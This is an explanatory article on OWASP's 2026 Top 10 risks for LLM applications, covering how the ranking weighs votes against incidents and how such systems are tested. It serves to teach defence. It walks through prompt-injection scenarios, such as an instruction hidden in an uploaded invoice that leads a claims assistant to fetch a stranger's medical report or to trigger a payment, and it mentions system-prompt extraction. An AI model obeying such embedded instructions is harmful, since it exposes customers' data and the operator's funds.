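# Ranking security threats to generative AI: the OWASP lists, their categories and how each is tested

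## Generative AI applications, security risks and the OWASP lists

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or code in response to a request. Text generators usually run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of writing and uses them to continue the text it receives. Companies usually offer customers a model as part of an *LLM application*, which includes the model and its prompts, data sources, tools and users. Security problems can start in the model, in the software around it, or in the way the two interact.

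The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a ranked list of the ten most serious risks in generative AI applications. The first edition dates from 2023 and the current one from August 2026. Each entry, called a *category*, has a number and a name, such as LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection.

### A claims assistant and one request

Suppose an insurer runs a claims assistant on its website. (The insurer and its figures are invented.) A policyholder logs in and asks, "Does my policy cover the water damage in my kitchen, and where has my claim got to?"

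The insurer's answers will come from a model that another company trained and a hosting company runs. Bloomberg Law describes *training* as adjusting a model's weights and parameters until they capture patterns in the training data. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine what the model produces. *Fine-tuning* is a second, much shorter round of training on narrower material. The insurer fine-tuned the model on a few thousand of its old claim letters so that answers would match its style and use the right insurance terms. This produced an *adapter*, a small file of extra weights that changes how the base model behaves without altering the original weights.

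Before the model runs, the application converts the question into an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares this vector with the stored vectors of passages from the insurer's policy documents, picks the five closest passages, and gives them to the model along with the question. This technique is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. The insurer can replace a policy document overnight, and the assistant will use the new wording the next morning with no retraining.

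The application then assembles the *context window*, which is all the text the model reads when it produces an answer, including instructions the user does not see. Its size is measurable in *tokens*, the chunks into which a model divides text. A token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. In this case the window holds:

- the system prompt, meaning the insurer's standing instructions, with the customer's name and claim number filled in: 800 tokens
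- a description of the one tool available, a lookup in the claims database: 180 tokens
- five passages from the policy documents: 3,000 tokens
- the customer's question: 20 tokens

The model can answer the first half of the question from these 4,000 tokens, but not the second. It therefore first outputs a structured request, about 50 tokens long, to run the lookup with the customer's claim number. The model has no connection to the database, so ordinary program code reads the request, runs the query, adds the claim record (450 tokens) to the window and calls the model again, now with 4,500 tokens of input. The model then outputs a 250-token answer for the customer.

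The hosting company bills by the token. For the customer's 20-token question, the insurer pays for 8,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens across the two calls. At an assumed $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, that comes to three cents. A script that asked the same question a million times would cost the insurer $30,000.

### Threat, vulnerability, risk, control, incident

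Security people use these five words with some care, and the claims lookup is enough to separate them.

Suppose the lookup's database account can read every customer's claims, and the code looks up whatever claim number the model supplies. That is a *vulnerability*, a weakness that makes some harm possible. A *threat* is a person or circumstance that could turn the weakness into harm. One threat is a divorcing policyholder who wants to read a spouse's injury claim. A threat can also be an accident, such as the model getting one digit of a claim number wrong.

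*Risk* combines the likelihood of a harmful event with the damage it would do. The same faulty lookup carries a small risk if the database holds only records of cracked windscreens and a much larger one if it holds medical reports. An *incident* is a harmful event that has happened, such as a customer receiving a stranger's medical report. An application can have a vulnerability for years without an incident. When an incident does happen, people outside the company may never hear of it.

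A *control* is a measure that makes a harmful event less likely or less damaging. The insurer could add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to discuss only the customer's own claims, but this works only as long as the model follows it. It could also change the lookup code to check each claim number against the logged-in account and refuse any mismatch, which works whatever the model produces.

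The first of these is so much weaker because of how a model receives its input. Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools, draws a comparison with databases. A programmer can use a parameterized query to send a database a command and a user's text separately, and the database will never run the text as a command. A model instead receives the insurer's instructions, the policy passages, the claim record and the customer's message as one stream of tokens, and nothing enforces a difference between the tokens the insurer wrote and those a stranger wrote. A sentence in an uploaded repair invoice can therefore work as an instruction if the application puts the invoice into the window.

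OWASP's project leads therefore advise developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" (Help Net Security, *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, 2026) and instead build the surrounding system so that a fooled model cannot break anything important. For the insurer, that means checking the claim number in code.

### What a Top 10 is for

OWASP describes itself as a foundation that improves software security through open-source projects and education, and it gives away all its material for free. Steve Wilson, who started the LLM list, recounts in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* that his colleague Jeff Williams wrote the first Top 10 in 2001 for web developers, most of whom had no idea how to build a secure site. Wilson showed Williams an early list of his own for language models, without mentioning that most of it was machine-generated, and Williams encouraged him.

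OWASP (2026) reports that hundreds of specialists contributed to the 2026 edition of the list, which had 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours. It also reports more than 30,000 members for the GenAI Security Project, the branch of OWASP that publishes the list, but these are LinkedIn members, so the figure is a better measure of interest than of work contributed. The 2026 edition was the first to rank the categories by reported incidents as well as by a vote among practitioners, with the vote carrying three quarters of the weight.

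In the repository for the list, OWASP calls it a "standard awareness document" and names developers, data scientists and security experts as its main readers. It is a starting point for people new to the field and a reference for the rest. As Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes, each entry describes a risk, some attack scenarios and some mitigations. Working through all ten entries can improve an application, but the list has no pass mark, does not lead to an OWASP certificate and is not legally binding.

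The list has acquired some authority anyway. Respan reports that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline, and CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes security teams using it to test deployments, define controls and document risk for auditors and boards. CyberSaint calls the lists "security standards", a stronger term than OWASP's own. Both companies sell to these people, so they have some interest in the list being seen as important. But the document's contents support their account. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that an appendix maps the ten categories to nine other frameworks, including the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST. Such an appendix is much more useful to a compliance officer than to a programmer fixing an application.

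### The ten categories in three editions

The definitions in the table condense OWASP's wording as reported by Respan, SC Media and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The rankings in earlier editions come from Respan's mapping. Cyber Compliance Watch lists the 2023 categories in the same order, which gives that mapping some support.

| 2026 category | What it covers | 2025 edition | 2023 edition |
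|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Input makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential, regulated or proprietary data leaves through an unauthorised channel | LLM02 | LLM06 |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | Surplus functions, permissions or autonomy let a bad output become a damaging action | LLM06 | LLM08, and part of LLM07 Insecure Plugin Design |
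| LLM04 Supply Chain | Outside models, data, adapters or other components are compromised or not what their labels state | LLM03 | LLM05 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, and part of LLM07 Insecure Plugin Design |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Tampering with data or weights, at any stage from training to retrieval, changes what the model does | LLM04 | LLM03 Training Data Poisoning |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use takes the service down, runs up its bill or lets someone clone the model | LLM10 | LLM04 Model Denial of Service, and LLM10 Model Theft |
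| LLM07 Misinformation | Wrong, incomplete or unsupported output is credible enough to influence a person or another program | LLM09 | LLM09 Overreliance |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Someone extracts or reconstructs material in the context window that users should not see | LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | No entry |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in similarity search expose data or corrupt the selection of text for the model | LLM08 | No entry |
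| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | The application passes model output to another component without checking it | LLM05 | LLM02 Insecure Output Handling |

Two entries from the 2023 list are no longer separate entries. Model Theft meant copying a model, for instance by querying it enough times to train an imitation on its answers. Because this takes many queries, OWASP now treats it as one consequence of uncontrolled use. OWASP split Insecure Plugin Design (a plugin is a tool the model can call) between Excessive Agency, which covers what a tool has permission to do, and Supply Chain, which covers where the tool came from.

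Some of the renamed entries also changed their subject. Overreliance was about users who trusted the model too much, while Misinformation is about the output, whether a person or another system acts on it. System Prompt Leakage covered only the standing instructions, while Hidden Context Exposure covers everything the application shows the model but not the user. For the claims assistant, that includes the description of the lookup tool. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes a case where an attacker obtains only such tool descriptions. No password leaks, but the attacker learns the tools' names and the parameters they accept, and can use them to target the next attempt.

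In 2026, OWASP widened its existing categories rather than adding new ones. Prompt Injection now covers instructions hidden in images or audio, and Data and Model Poisoning covers fine-tuning that removes a model's safety behaviour. According to Respan, OWASP reasoned that thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no benefit.

DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes a diagram in the 2026 document that arranges the ten categories in three concentric rings, according to their role in an attack. The outer ring contains the ways in (Prompt Injection, Supply Chain, and Data and Model Poisoning). The middle ring contains the weaknesses that carry an attack further (Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling). The centre contains the harms (Sensitive Information Disclosure, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation).

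A single incident at the insurer can therefore involve several categories. A fraudster hides an instruction in a repair invoice (Prompt Injection), the lookup has permission to read everybody's claims (Excessive Agency), and a stranger's medical report appears on the screen (Sensitive Information Disclosure). All three categories apply, so the incident has no single correct label. The ranking is also slightly odd because it compares weaknesses with the harm they can lead to.

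### Why a number needs its year

Only Prompt Injection has kept one number through all three editions. Eight of the ten numbers changed their meaning between 2025 and 2026 alone.

LLM06 is especially easy to misread because it referred to Sensitive Information Disclosure in the 2023 edition, Excessive Agency in 2025 and Unbounded Consumption in 2026. If the insurer's auditor left a note reading "LLM06: open, fix before launch", an engineer who looked it up in the current list would put a spending cap on the assistant. But if the auditor had used the 2025 edition, the note would have meant that the claims lookup had too many permissions, which a spending cap doesn't fix. The engineer would close the finding and leave the vulnerability in place. LLM03, LLM04, LLM05, LLM07 and LLM08 have also each had three different meanings in three editions.

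Writing the year into the identifier, as in LLM06:2026, solves this. It has to be the year of the edition, which is not always the year of publication. OWASP (2024), for example, announced the 2025 edition in November 2024. Even "the latest edition" was ambiguous for a while this summer. OWASP (2026) dates the new document 3 August and Infosecurity Magazine gives 4 August, but Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found on 12 August that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the newest.

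### The model as a component and the model as an actor

OWASP publishes a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, whose first edition came out on 9 December 2025. In an agentic application, the model carries out tasks through a series of actions instead of only supplying text. The LLM list covers a model that is a component inside an application. The project leads, quoted by Help Net Security, say the risk moves to the agentic list "the moment that model becomes an actor", meaning that it can use tools, remembers earlier sessions and triggers effects in other systems.

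Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* turns this into three questions to ask of any AI component: whether it can call tools or invoke other systems, whether it carries state from one session to the next, and what it can write to and what depends on that. The claims assistant can call one tool, a lookup. It carries no state between sessions, because the application discards the context window when the customer logs out. It can't write to anything, because the lookup is read-only.

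The claims assistant meets only one of OWASP's conditions for an actor. It seems more sensible to read the conditions together, as describing a system that acts over time and changes things, and on that reading the assistant is still a component. On a strict reading, meeting one condition might be enough to make it an actor, but then Excessive Agency, which is largely about tools and their permissions, would hardly belong in third place on the list for components. The line is still blurry, and OWASP seems to recognize this. Invicti reports that the entries for Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption refer readers to the agentic list, and OWASP advises using both lists for systems near the boundary.

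The agentic list would also apply if the insurer let the assistant approve payments under $500 and remember earlier conversations with each customer. An instruction hidden in a March invoice could then stay in the assistant's memory until June and trigger a payment.

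## How votes and recorded incidents set the ranking

OWASP ordered the 2023 and 2025 lists by vote because it had little other evidence. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security vendor, that the risks were purely theoretical when the project drew up its first list, and that 2026 was the first year with enough incident data to influence the order. That year, OWASP shifted a quarter of the weight from the vote to a collection of reported incidents, the *incident record*.

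Voters ranked Prompt Injection first, but it comes twelfth in the incident record, according to RockCyber, a security blog whose author writes as one of the people who compared the two rankings. Prompt Injection still heads the list. OWASP attributes the gap to teams defending against it so heavily that few successful attacks become public. Whether this is right matters to anyone who uses the list to decide what to fix first.

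### Who voted, and on what question

Help Net Security describes the earlier editions as the work of "hundreds of practitioners voting on which risks matter most". Hundreds of specialists also contributed to the 2026 edition, but according to RockCyber, the vote itself was a survey of roughly 29 practitioners.

Both numbers can be true, because hundreds of people may have drafted and reviewed entries while about 29 filled in the survey behind the ranking. OWASP describes who developed the document but doesn't specify who voted, which fits this reading. Some accounts treat the two groups as one. Invicti, for example, defends the three-quarters weight by arguing that one year of incident data shouldn't override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. That defence is much weaker if only about 29 of them voted.

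Suppose 29 votes counted equally with one another, as did the 6,639 incidents OWASP classified. Each vote would then determine about 2.6% of the result and each incident about 0.004%, so one vote would count as much as 687 incidents. A sample of 29 is also imprecise. If half the voters put a category in their top three, the true share among all practitioners could be from about 32% to 68%, and even that range assumes a random sample, which a group of volunteers is not. With 300 voters, the range would shrink to between 44% and 56%. These problems matter little for Prompt Injection if nearly everyone put it first, but in the middle of the list, two or three people changing their minds could swap neighbouring entries.

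The question is also somewhat ambiguous. A risk can "matter most" because it would do the most damage without defences, because it does the most damage despite them, or because it takes up most of a security team's time. An engineer who has spent a year filtering prompts could reasonably rank Prompt Injection first for the last reason, even if hardly any attacks have got through. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and focus on, while the incident data shows what has caused harm. Mend.io adds that these practitioners are used to thinking about attackers, which would lead them to underrate failures that don't involve one.

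### What went into the incident record

OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Its project team built classifiers, programs that sort records into categories. These sorted 6,639 records and set aside the other 1,075, about 14%, for lack of detail. If vague reports are more common in some categories than in others, leaving them out will have skewed the counts.

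A fair part of OWASP's incident record probably consists of vulnerabilities rather than harmful events. One of the sources RockCyber names is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the standard public catalogue of security flaws in software products, which lists weaknesses whether or not anyone has exploited them. OWASP would not be alone in this, since *genai incidents*, a separate public index, openly counts disclosed vulnerabilities and attacks that researchers have only demonstrated, alongside real breaches.

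If the faulty lookup in the insurer's claims assistant is in the insurer's own code, it will normally get no CVE entry, because nobody else runs that code. A customer could receive a stranger's medical report and the incident would still go unrecorded unless somebody told the press. The same fault in an open-source package can get an entry before anyone has misused it.

A count of records also ignores damage. One leaked system prompt and one leaked database of medical reports would each add one to a total. (Weighing likelihood against impact is easier for one particular system, which is the job of the OWASP AI Exchange.)

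### What a quarter of the weight can do

A weight of three quarters to one quarter doesn't fix an order until someone decides what to multiply by the weights. The simplest choice is each category's place. A category's score would then be

score = 0.75 × (place in the vote) + 0.25 × (place in the record),

and the lowest score would win. The table applies this to the top three. It uses the reported places for Prompt Injection. For the other two it assumes places that match the reports of close agreement between vote and record.

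| Category | Place in the vote | Place in the record | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Excessive Agency | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 12 | 3.75 |

Under this formula, Prompt Injection would have dropped to third. To stay ahead of a category ranked second in both the vote and the record, it would have needed to rank fourth or better in the record. Alternatively, OWASP could have lowered the record's weight from 25% to below one eleventh, or about 9%. With a weight of *w* on the record, Prompt Injection scores 1 + 11*w*, which is under 2 only below that threshold.

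So unless those assumed places are far wrong, OWASP didn't simply average places. It may have averaged scores, which preserve the size of a lead. Suppose the vote and the record both use a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means worse. Prompt Injection gets 95 in the vote and 5 in the record, and Disclosure gets 70 and 65. The weighted totals are 72.5 and 68.75, which puts Prompt Injection first. If Disclosure got 80 in the vote instead, its total would be 76.25 and it would rank first. In general, Prompt Injection stays ahead when its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the record.

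The scale of the record score matters as much as its weight. In the example, record scores span most of the range from 0 to 100. If the score were instead a category's share of all incidents, the differences would be much smaller. With 2% of incidents for Prompt Injection and 15% for Disclosure, Prompt Injection would trail by only 13 points, and a lead of about 4.5 points in the vote would be enough to rank it above Disclosure. The record would still have a quarter of the weight but very little effect on the ranking.

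A third possibility is that the editors made an exception for Prompt Injection. Invicti seems to describe one when it calls the defence effect the main reason Prompt Injection keeps the top spot despite the data. But ReversingLabs, paraphrasing the project leaders, reports that the balance between vote and record determined every final ranking, which would rule out an exception. Averaging scores is the explanation that fits both the weights and the result without an exception. Confirming it would require the vote totals and incident counts for every candidate, and the scale OWASP used for them.

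The project leaders, quoted by Help Net Security, chose the split because the list "is a consensus product" and one noisy year should not overturn practitioners' judgment. They thought giving incidents a quarter of the weight was enough to move an entry by a tier where belief and evidence were far apart. That is reasonable for new and messy data, but it means the 2026 order is still mostly a ranking of opinion, with incidents as a correction.

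### Where the vote and the record agree

The votes and the recorded incidents agree on Sensitive Information Disclosure, which stayed second. Invicti calls it the only entry on which they fully agree. They also agree on Excessive Agency, and Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in OWASP's release, thinks the agreement is clearest there. These two positions are better supported than the others because two imperfect measures agree on them.

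Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disputes the conclusion OWASP draws from the Excessive Agency result. He told ReversingLabs that a system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so limiting that agency could make it less secure. His objection is more to the remedy than to the evidence, because damage from agents with too many permissions can be common even if a well-designed agent would be good at repairs.

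Misinformation showed the opposite pattern to Prompt Injection. Voters put it near the bottom, but it came near the top by incident count, and it rose from ninth to seventh on the final list. Invicti gives an invented example of the kind of failure that voters may overlook. Without any attack, a coding assistant reports a serious flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. If the assistant could also change production systems, the same mistake could do far more harm.

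Invicti also describes Misinformation's gap between vote and record as the widest on the list. Taken as places, that is hard to square with Prompt Injection's first and twelfth, a gap of eleven. Misinformation would have to be something like thirteenth in the vote and first in the record. Either OWASP considered at least thirteen candidates or the comparison was between scores. (It could also just be loose wording in a vendor's blog post.)

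### Which entries moved, and why Unbounded Consumption rose

In Invicti's own summary, Unbounded Consumption rose four places, from tenth to sixth, while Excessive Agency rose three, from sixth to third. This contradicts Invicti's claim that Excessive Agency made the biggest climb on the list.

In a fixed list of ten, some entries must fall when others rise. Excessive Agency, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation rose nine places in total, so other entries fell nine. Improper Output Handling fell five, and Supply Chain, Data and Model Poisoning, Hidden Context Exposure, and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses fell one each. A fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a risk has shrunk. Patel made this point to ReversingLabs about output handling, calling its fall "a relative move on a crowded list".

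Sources differ on why Unbounded Consumption rose. Help Net Security and Mend.io attribute it to practitioners, who now give more weight to the exhaustion of resources and budgets. Invicti links the rise to a change in the entry itself, which used to be about denial of service and now centres on *cost asymmetry*, where a request costs the sender almost nothing and the operator a great deal. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP attributes the rise to the resources and costs needed to tackle the problem.

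The vote is the most likely cause. Mend.io and Help Net Security both cite it directly, although their wording is so similar that their accounts may not be independent. Invicti's account is compatible with it, because voters may have responded to the new framing or to the bills that inspired it. Infosecurity Magazine's version looks like a misreading, because the passage that Invicti quotes from the 2026 list is about the cost of being attacked, when attackers trigger expensive computation, and doesn't mention the cost of defense.

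### The defence effect

OWASP argues that the incident count understates the risk of Prompt Injection. The argument assumes that attackers try it often, because they can try it wherever a model reads text from strangers, that security teams know this and put a lot of work into stopping it, that their work stops most attempts, and that public databases mainly record attempts that succeed. It also assumes that teams put more of this effort into prompt injection than into other risks, or that the effort works better there, since a reduction that applied equally to every category would leave the order unchanged.

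It is hard to tell from a count whether this holds, because the number of recorded incidents in a category is roughly the product of four quantities: the number of attempts, the share that succeed, the share of successes that become public, and the share of those that someone files under that category. The table shows three hypothetical scenarios that would each produce 200 recorded prompt injections.

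| | Attempts | Succeed | Become public | Filed as prompt injection | In the record | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 10,000 | 4% | 50% | 100% | 200 | 400 |
| Small risk | 1,000 | 40% | 50% | 100% | 200 | 400 |
| Wrong labels | 4,000 | 40% | 50% | 25% | 200 | 1,600 |

The practical advice differs in each case. If the defences are strong, the team needs to maintain them, because at the 40% success rate of the other two rows there would be 4,000 successful attacks instead of 400. If the risk is small, the team could move some of its money elsewhere. If the labels are wrong, there are four times as many successful attacks as in the other two cases, and the extra ones are recorded under other names.

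Whether the count of 200 understates the threat also depends on whether the threat is measured with or without current defences. If defences are strong, the count is a fair guide to how often attacks succeed today but a poor guide to what would happen without those defences. A company launching its first chatbot needs to know what would happen without them, while a company that already has good controls needs to know how often attacks still succeed so it can decide where to spend next.

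The defence effect is plausible, but there is little other evidence for it. Teams spend money defending against prompt injection, and DCOD attributes its near absence from public databases to the filters that companies have put in front of their models. But OWASP's advice assumes that someone will get past such filters, and Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Both points are somewhat hard to reconcile with the claim that filters stop enough attacks to keep prompt injection out of the databases.

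Perhaps the two are consistent because attackers do fool the models, but the surrounding systems contain the damage, so there's nothing to report. For example, the insurer's assistant might follow an instruction hidden in an invoice and request a stranger's claim, but the lookup code would block the request. That would be a kind of defence effect, but it would also mean that a successful prompt injection often does no harm, which is an argument for ranking it lower, at least for well-built systems.

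Disclosure is harder to reconcile with the argument that heavy defence lowers incident counts. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, which voters ranked second, so leaks should be scarce in the record too, but the record matches the vote. If the argument is right, there must be some reason why the same kind of effort reduces recorded prompt injections but not recorded leaks.

The defence effect also fits vulnerability databases badly. A filter that blocks an attack on one company's chatbot doesn't remove a flaw from a public catalogue. People also find and publish more flaws of a given type when they hunt for them more, so heavy attention to prompt injection could easily raise its count. The defence effect makes more sense for a database of harms, where a blocked attack leaves no harm to record.

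Finally, the argument can justify the top ranking with almost any data, because few incidents would mean that the defences are working and many would mean that the risk is high. Invicti reasons this way when it tells readers that low incident counts mean the defences are working. Low counts might also mean that attackers have found easier ways in.

### Is the risk smaller than practitioners believe?

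The simplest alternative explanation is that voters overrate prompt injection. It's the oldest and best-known weakness specific to language models, and people tend to overrate dangers they hear about constantly. Voters' focus on attackers would explain both big mismatches, with Prompt Injection too high in the vote and Misinformation too low. The defence effect explains the low incident count for Prompt Injection, but not the high count for Misinformation. To explain that, OWASP has to add that teams haven't yet noticed how dangerous wrong answers are.

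A record of past incidents, however, is a poor guide when the technology is changing quickly. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces when the list began, but that by 2026 agents with memory and access to files had become the norm. Fooling an agent may lead to a deleted database rather than the embarrassing reply a chatbot might give. Voters may have been anticipating that change, and a count of old incidents couldn't prove them wrong. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as a growing and mostly undefended route. If so, good defences can't explain a shortage of incidents there, but it could be that attackers had only just started to use it.

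A low count alone therefore doesn't show that the risk is small, but it should make people less sure that the risk is the biggest one.

### What labels miss: a study of GitHub advisories

Alternatively, prompt injections may be in the databases under different names, because the person who writes up an incident may record only its last step. The fraudster's repair invoice, for example, fell under three of OWASP's categories, but the obvious label for it is "data leak". This would explain why disclosure appears in the record as expected while prompt injection hardly appears. People notice disclosure because it is a harm, but they have to reconstruct the incident afterwards to identify prompt injection as the way in.

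In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied the advisories that GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, publishes about security flaws in software packages. Each advisory can carry labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw. The researchers searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain" and got 295 matches, which affected 133 packages.

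They then checked what the packages do. Of the 295 advisories, 226 concerned packages built around language models, 34 concerned supporting software that language-model applications often use, and 35 had little to do with language models. They drew a random sample of 100 from the 260 in the first two groups. Two of the researchers independently read each advisory and gave it one or more categories from OWASP's 2025 list, or "miscellaneous" if none fitted. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect), and settled their differences by discussion.

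One advisory in the set concerns spacy-llm, a package for using language models in text processing. Its CWE label, code injection, is correct because an attacker could make the package run code of their choosing. But the label doesn't show that the attack uses a prompt template, and advisories have no field for whether a language model was involved. Someone who sorted them by CWE label would find familiar flaws such as command injection and unsafe data loading, but could not tell which ones an attacker could reach through a prompt.

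The researchers' own reading gave a different picture. The table sets their counts beside the 2026 ranking. An advisory can count in several rows.

| Category | Advisories out of 100 | Place in the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Supply Chain | 44 | 4 |
| Excessive Agency | 20 | 3 |
| Prompt Injection | 18 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 17 | 2 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 17 | 6 |
| Improper Output Handling | 12 | 10 |
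| Data and Model Poisoning | 7 | 5 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 1 | 9 |
| System Prompt Leakage (now Hidden Context Exposure) | 0 | 8 |
| Misinformation | 0 | 7 |

Prompt Injection ranks twelfth in OWASP's record and third in this sample, where one advisory separates third place from fifth. The exact rank in the sample therefore means little, but 18 in 100 is a substantial share.

Of the 100 advisories, 37 had more than one label. Prompt Injection appeared with Improper Output Handling in ten advisories and with Excessive Agency in ten, and all three appeared together in seven. So about 13 of the 18 prompt injections also belonged to at least one of the other two categories. For example, any of the three labels would fit one advisory in which an attacker's prompt influences the arguments that a model passes to a tool, the application fails to check them, and the tool executes them.

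If each advisory could have only one label and the readers always chose the later step, Prompt Injection would lose those 13 advisories and keep five. With the other counts unchanged, it would fall from third place to seventh on the same set of advisories.

This is decent evidence that labels can hide prompt injections, but it doesn't show that they did so in OWASP's record. The two researchers found the prompts by reading advisories. OWASP's classifiers read the incident records, so a good classifier might find the prompts too. The explanation holds only if the classifiers missed things a careful person would have caught, or if they had to choose one category per incident and tended to choose the category for the outcome.

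The samples also differ. GitHub advisories cover packages that other people install, which largely explains why Supply Chain leads with 44. They included no cases of Misinformation, which is near the top of OWASP's record. A chatbot's wrong answer isn't a flaw that someone can report against a package, so OWASP's Misinformation incidents very probably came from the database of AI harms. If so, the category's place in the record depends heavily on how many entries OWASP took from each kind of database. Twice as many harm reports would have moved Misinformation up and Prompt Injection down, without any change in how often either occurs.

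### How merging and splitting categories changes the order

A category's rank also depends on how broadly OWASP defines it. Supply Chain leads the GitHub sample with 44 advisories. If OWASP had split it into separate entries for packages, models and plugins, with 15, 15 and 14 advisories, none would have ranked higher than fifth. The total risk from outside components would be the same, but a reader who looked only at the top four would miss it.

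Merging entries has the opposite effect, but an incident that carries both labels counts only once. In the sample, Prompt Injection has 18 advisories and Improper Output Handling has 12. Ten advisories carry both labels, so a merged entry would have 20 and tie with Excessive Agency for second place.

Splitting a category divides its votes in the same way. If 12 of 29 voters consider outside components the biggest risk and eight choose data leaks, outside components win. If models and packages were separate entries, those 12 voters might divide seven to five, and data leaks would win with eight.

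OWASP has redrawn its category boundaries in every edition, which is how the 2023 entries on model theft and insecure plugins disappeared. A twelfth place in the incident record implies that the classifiers used at least twelve categories in 2026, of which ten made the list. A broader definition does not guarantee a higher place. OWASP expanded Improper Output Handling in 2026, including by adding output that contains control codes for a programmer's terminal, but the entry still fell five places.

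### What data would settle it

The easiest test would be to have people reread a random sample of the 6,639 classified incidents. They would record how the attacker got in, if there was one, separately from the resulting harm, and could assign as many categories as applied. A sample of 400 would give a margin of error of at most about five percentage points. If prompt injection was the way in for a fifth of the sample, bad labels would explain most of the discrepancy. A result of 2% would rule out that explanation, at least for incidents whose records describe the cause.

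Measuring the defence effect requires data on attacks that failed. Companies that filter prompts have logs of what they blocked, and pooling counts of attempts and successes from a few hundred applications would show how often attackers try prompt injection. OWASP's list for web applications already draws on test data from many organisations. Someone would still need to check the filter logs by hand, since a filter that blocks harmless messages would inflate the number of attempts.

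Comparing companies with similar applications would also help. If defences are keeping the count down, companies with weak defences should suffer many more successful prompt injections than those with strong ones, whereas if attackers rarely try, both groups should have few. The comparison would have to adjust for how much each company has to lose, because companies with more to lose tend to buy better defences and also attract more attackers. A simple tally of incidents per company could therefore easily mislead.

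## What security testing involves and what a result shows

An insurer that wants to know whether its claims assistant is safe to launch can pay people to attack it, without waiting for better incident data. How much the insurer learns depends mainly on what the testers can see and how many times they try.

### Scans, penetration tests, red teams and audits

A company that asks for a "security test" could get any of four quite different services.

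In a *vulnerability scan*, a program automatically compares the application's packages and settings with a catalogue of known flaws, or sends the application a fixed set of inputs and checks the responses for warning signs. Scans take little enough effort to run every night. They work best for Supply Chain, because a program can look up a known flaw in a package, and they can find some cases of Improper Output Handling. Some scanners also send well-known prompt injections. Srivastava notes in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* that scanning can catch known attack patterns, but that finding abuse of business rules and tampering with retrieved documents generally takes manual work. A scan would probably miss the faulty claims lookup, because a successful lookup looks the same whoever owns the claim.

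In a *penetration test*, people attack the application with the owner's permission and try to find as many exploitable weaknesses as they can within an agreed scope. They can follow up hints, so they also cover Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Sensitive Information Disclosure. They can test Unbounded Consumption too if a spending limit is agreed first. They rarely cover anything that happened before the insurer assembled the application, such as tampering with the base model's training data.

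A *red-team exercise* starts from a goal, such as obtaining a stranger's medical report, and the team may use any route the rules allow. The team might combine an instruction hidden in an invoice with a lookup that has too many permissions. Testers who took the categories one at a time could miss that combination. The exercise also shows whether the insurer's staff notice an attack in progress. But a team that reaches its goal by one route may stop there, so the result isn't a survey of all ten categories.

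For AI, "red teaming" often has a narrower meaning. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, describes it in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* as attacking a model with a range of prompts to see whether it can generate harmful content. An insurer that buys "red teaming" should check whether the team will attack the whole assistant or only the model.

In an *audit of documents*, an auditor reads contracts, permission lists, records of where data came from and earlier test reports, and compares them with a set of requirements, without attacking the system. OWASP publishes one such set, the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), now at version 1.0, which provides detailed controls for the risks on its Top 10 lists. For the early stages of Supply Chain and Data and Model Poisoning, an audit is often the only practical option, because a company that rents a model can't examine its training data.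 An audit can also find Excessive Agency if the permission list gives the lookup access to every claim. But documents can be wrong. The list might limit the lookup to the customer's own claims while the database account can still read all of them.

### What testers can see and change

Testers with *conversation-only access* can type messages, upload files and read the answers, as a customer can. This is a realistic position for an outside attacker, but it leaves testers guessing about a lot. A model asked for its system prompt may make up a convincing one, and a tester without the real prompt can't tell whether it is real. The tester also can't see a database lookup that the assistant ran but didn't mention.

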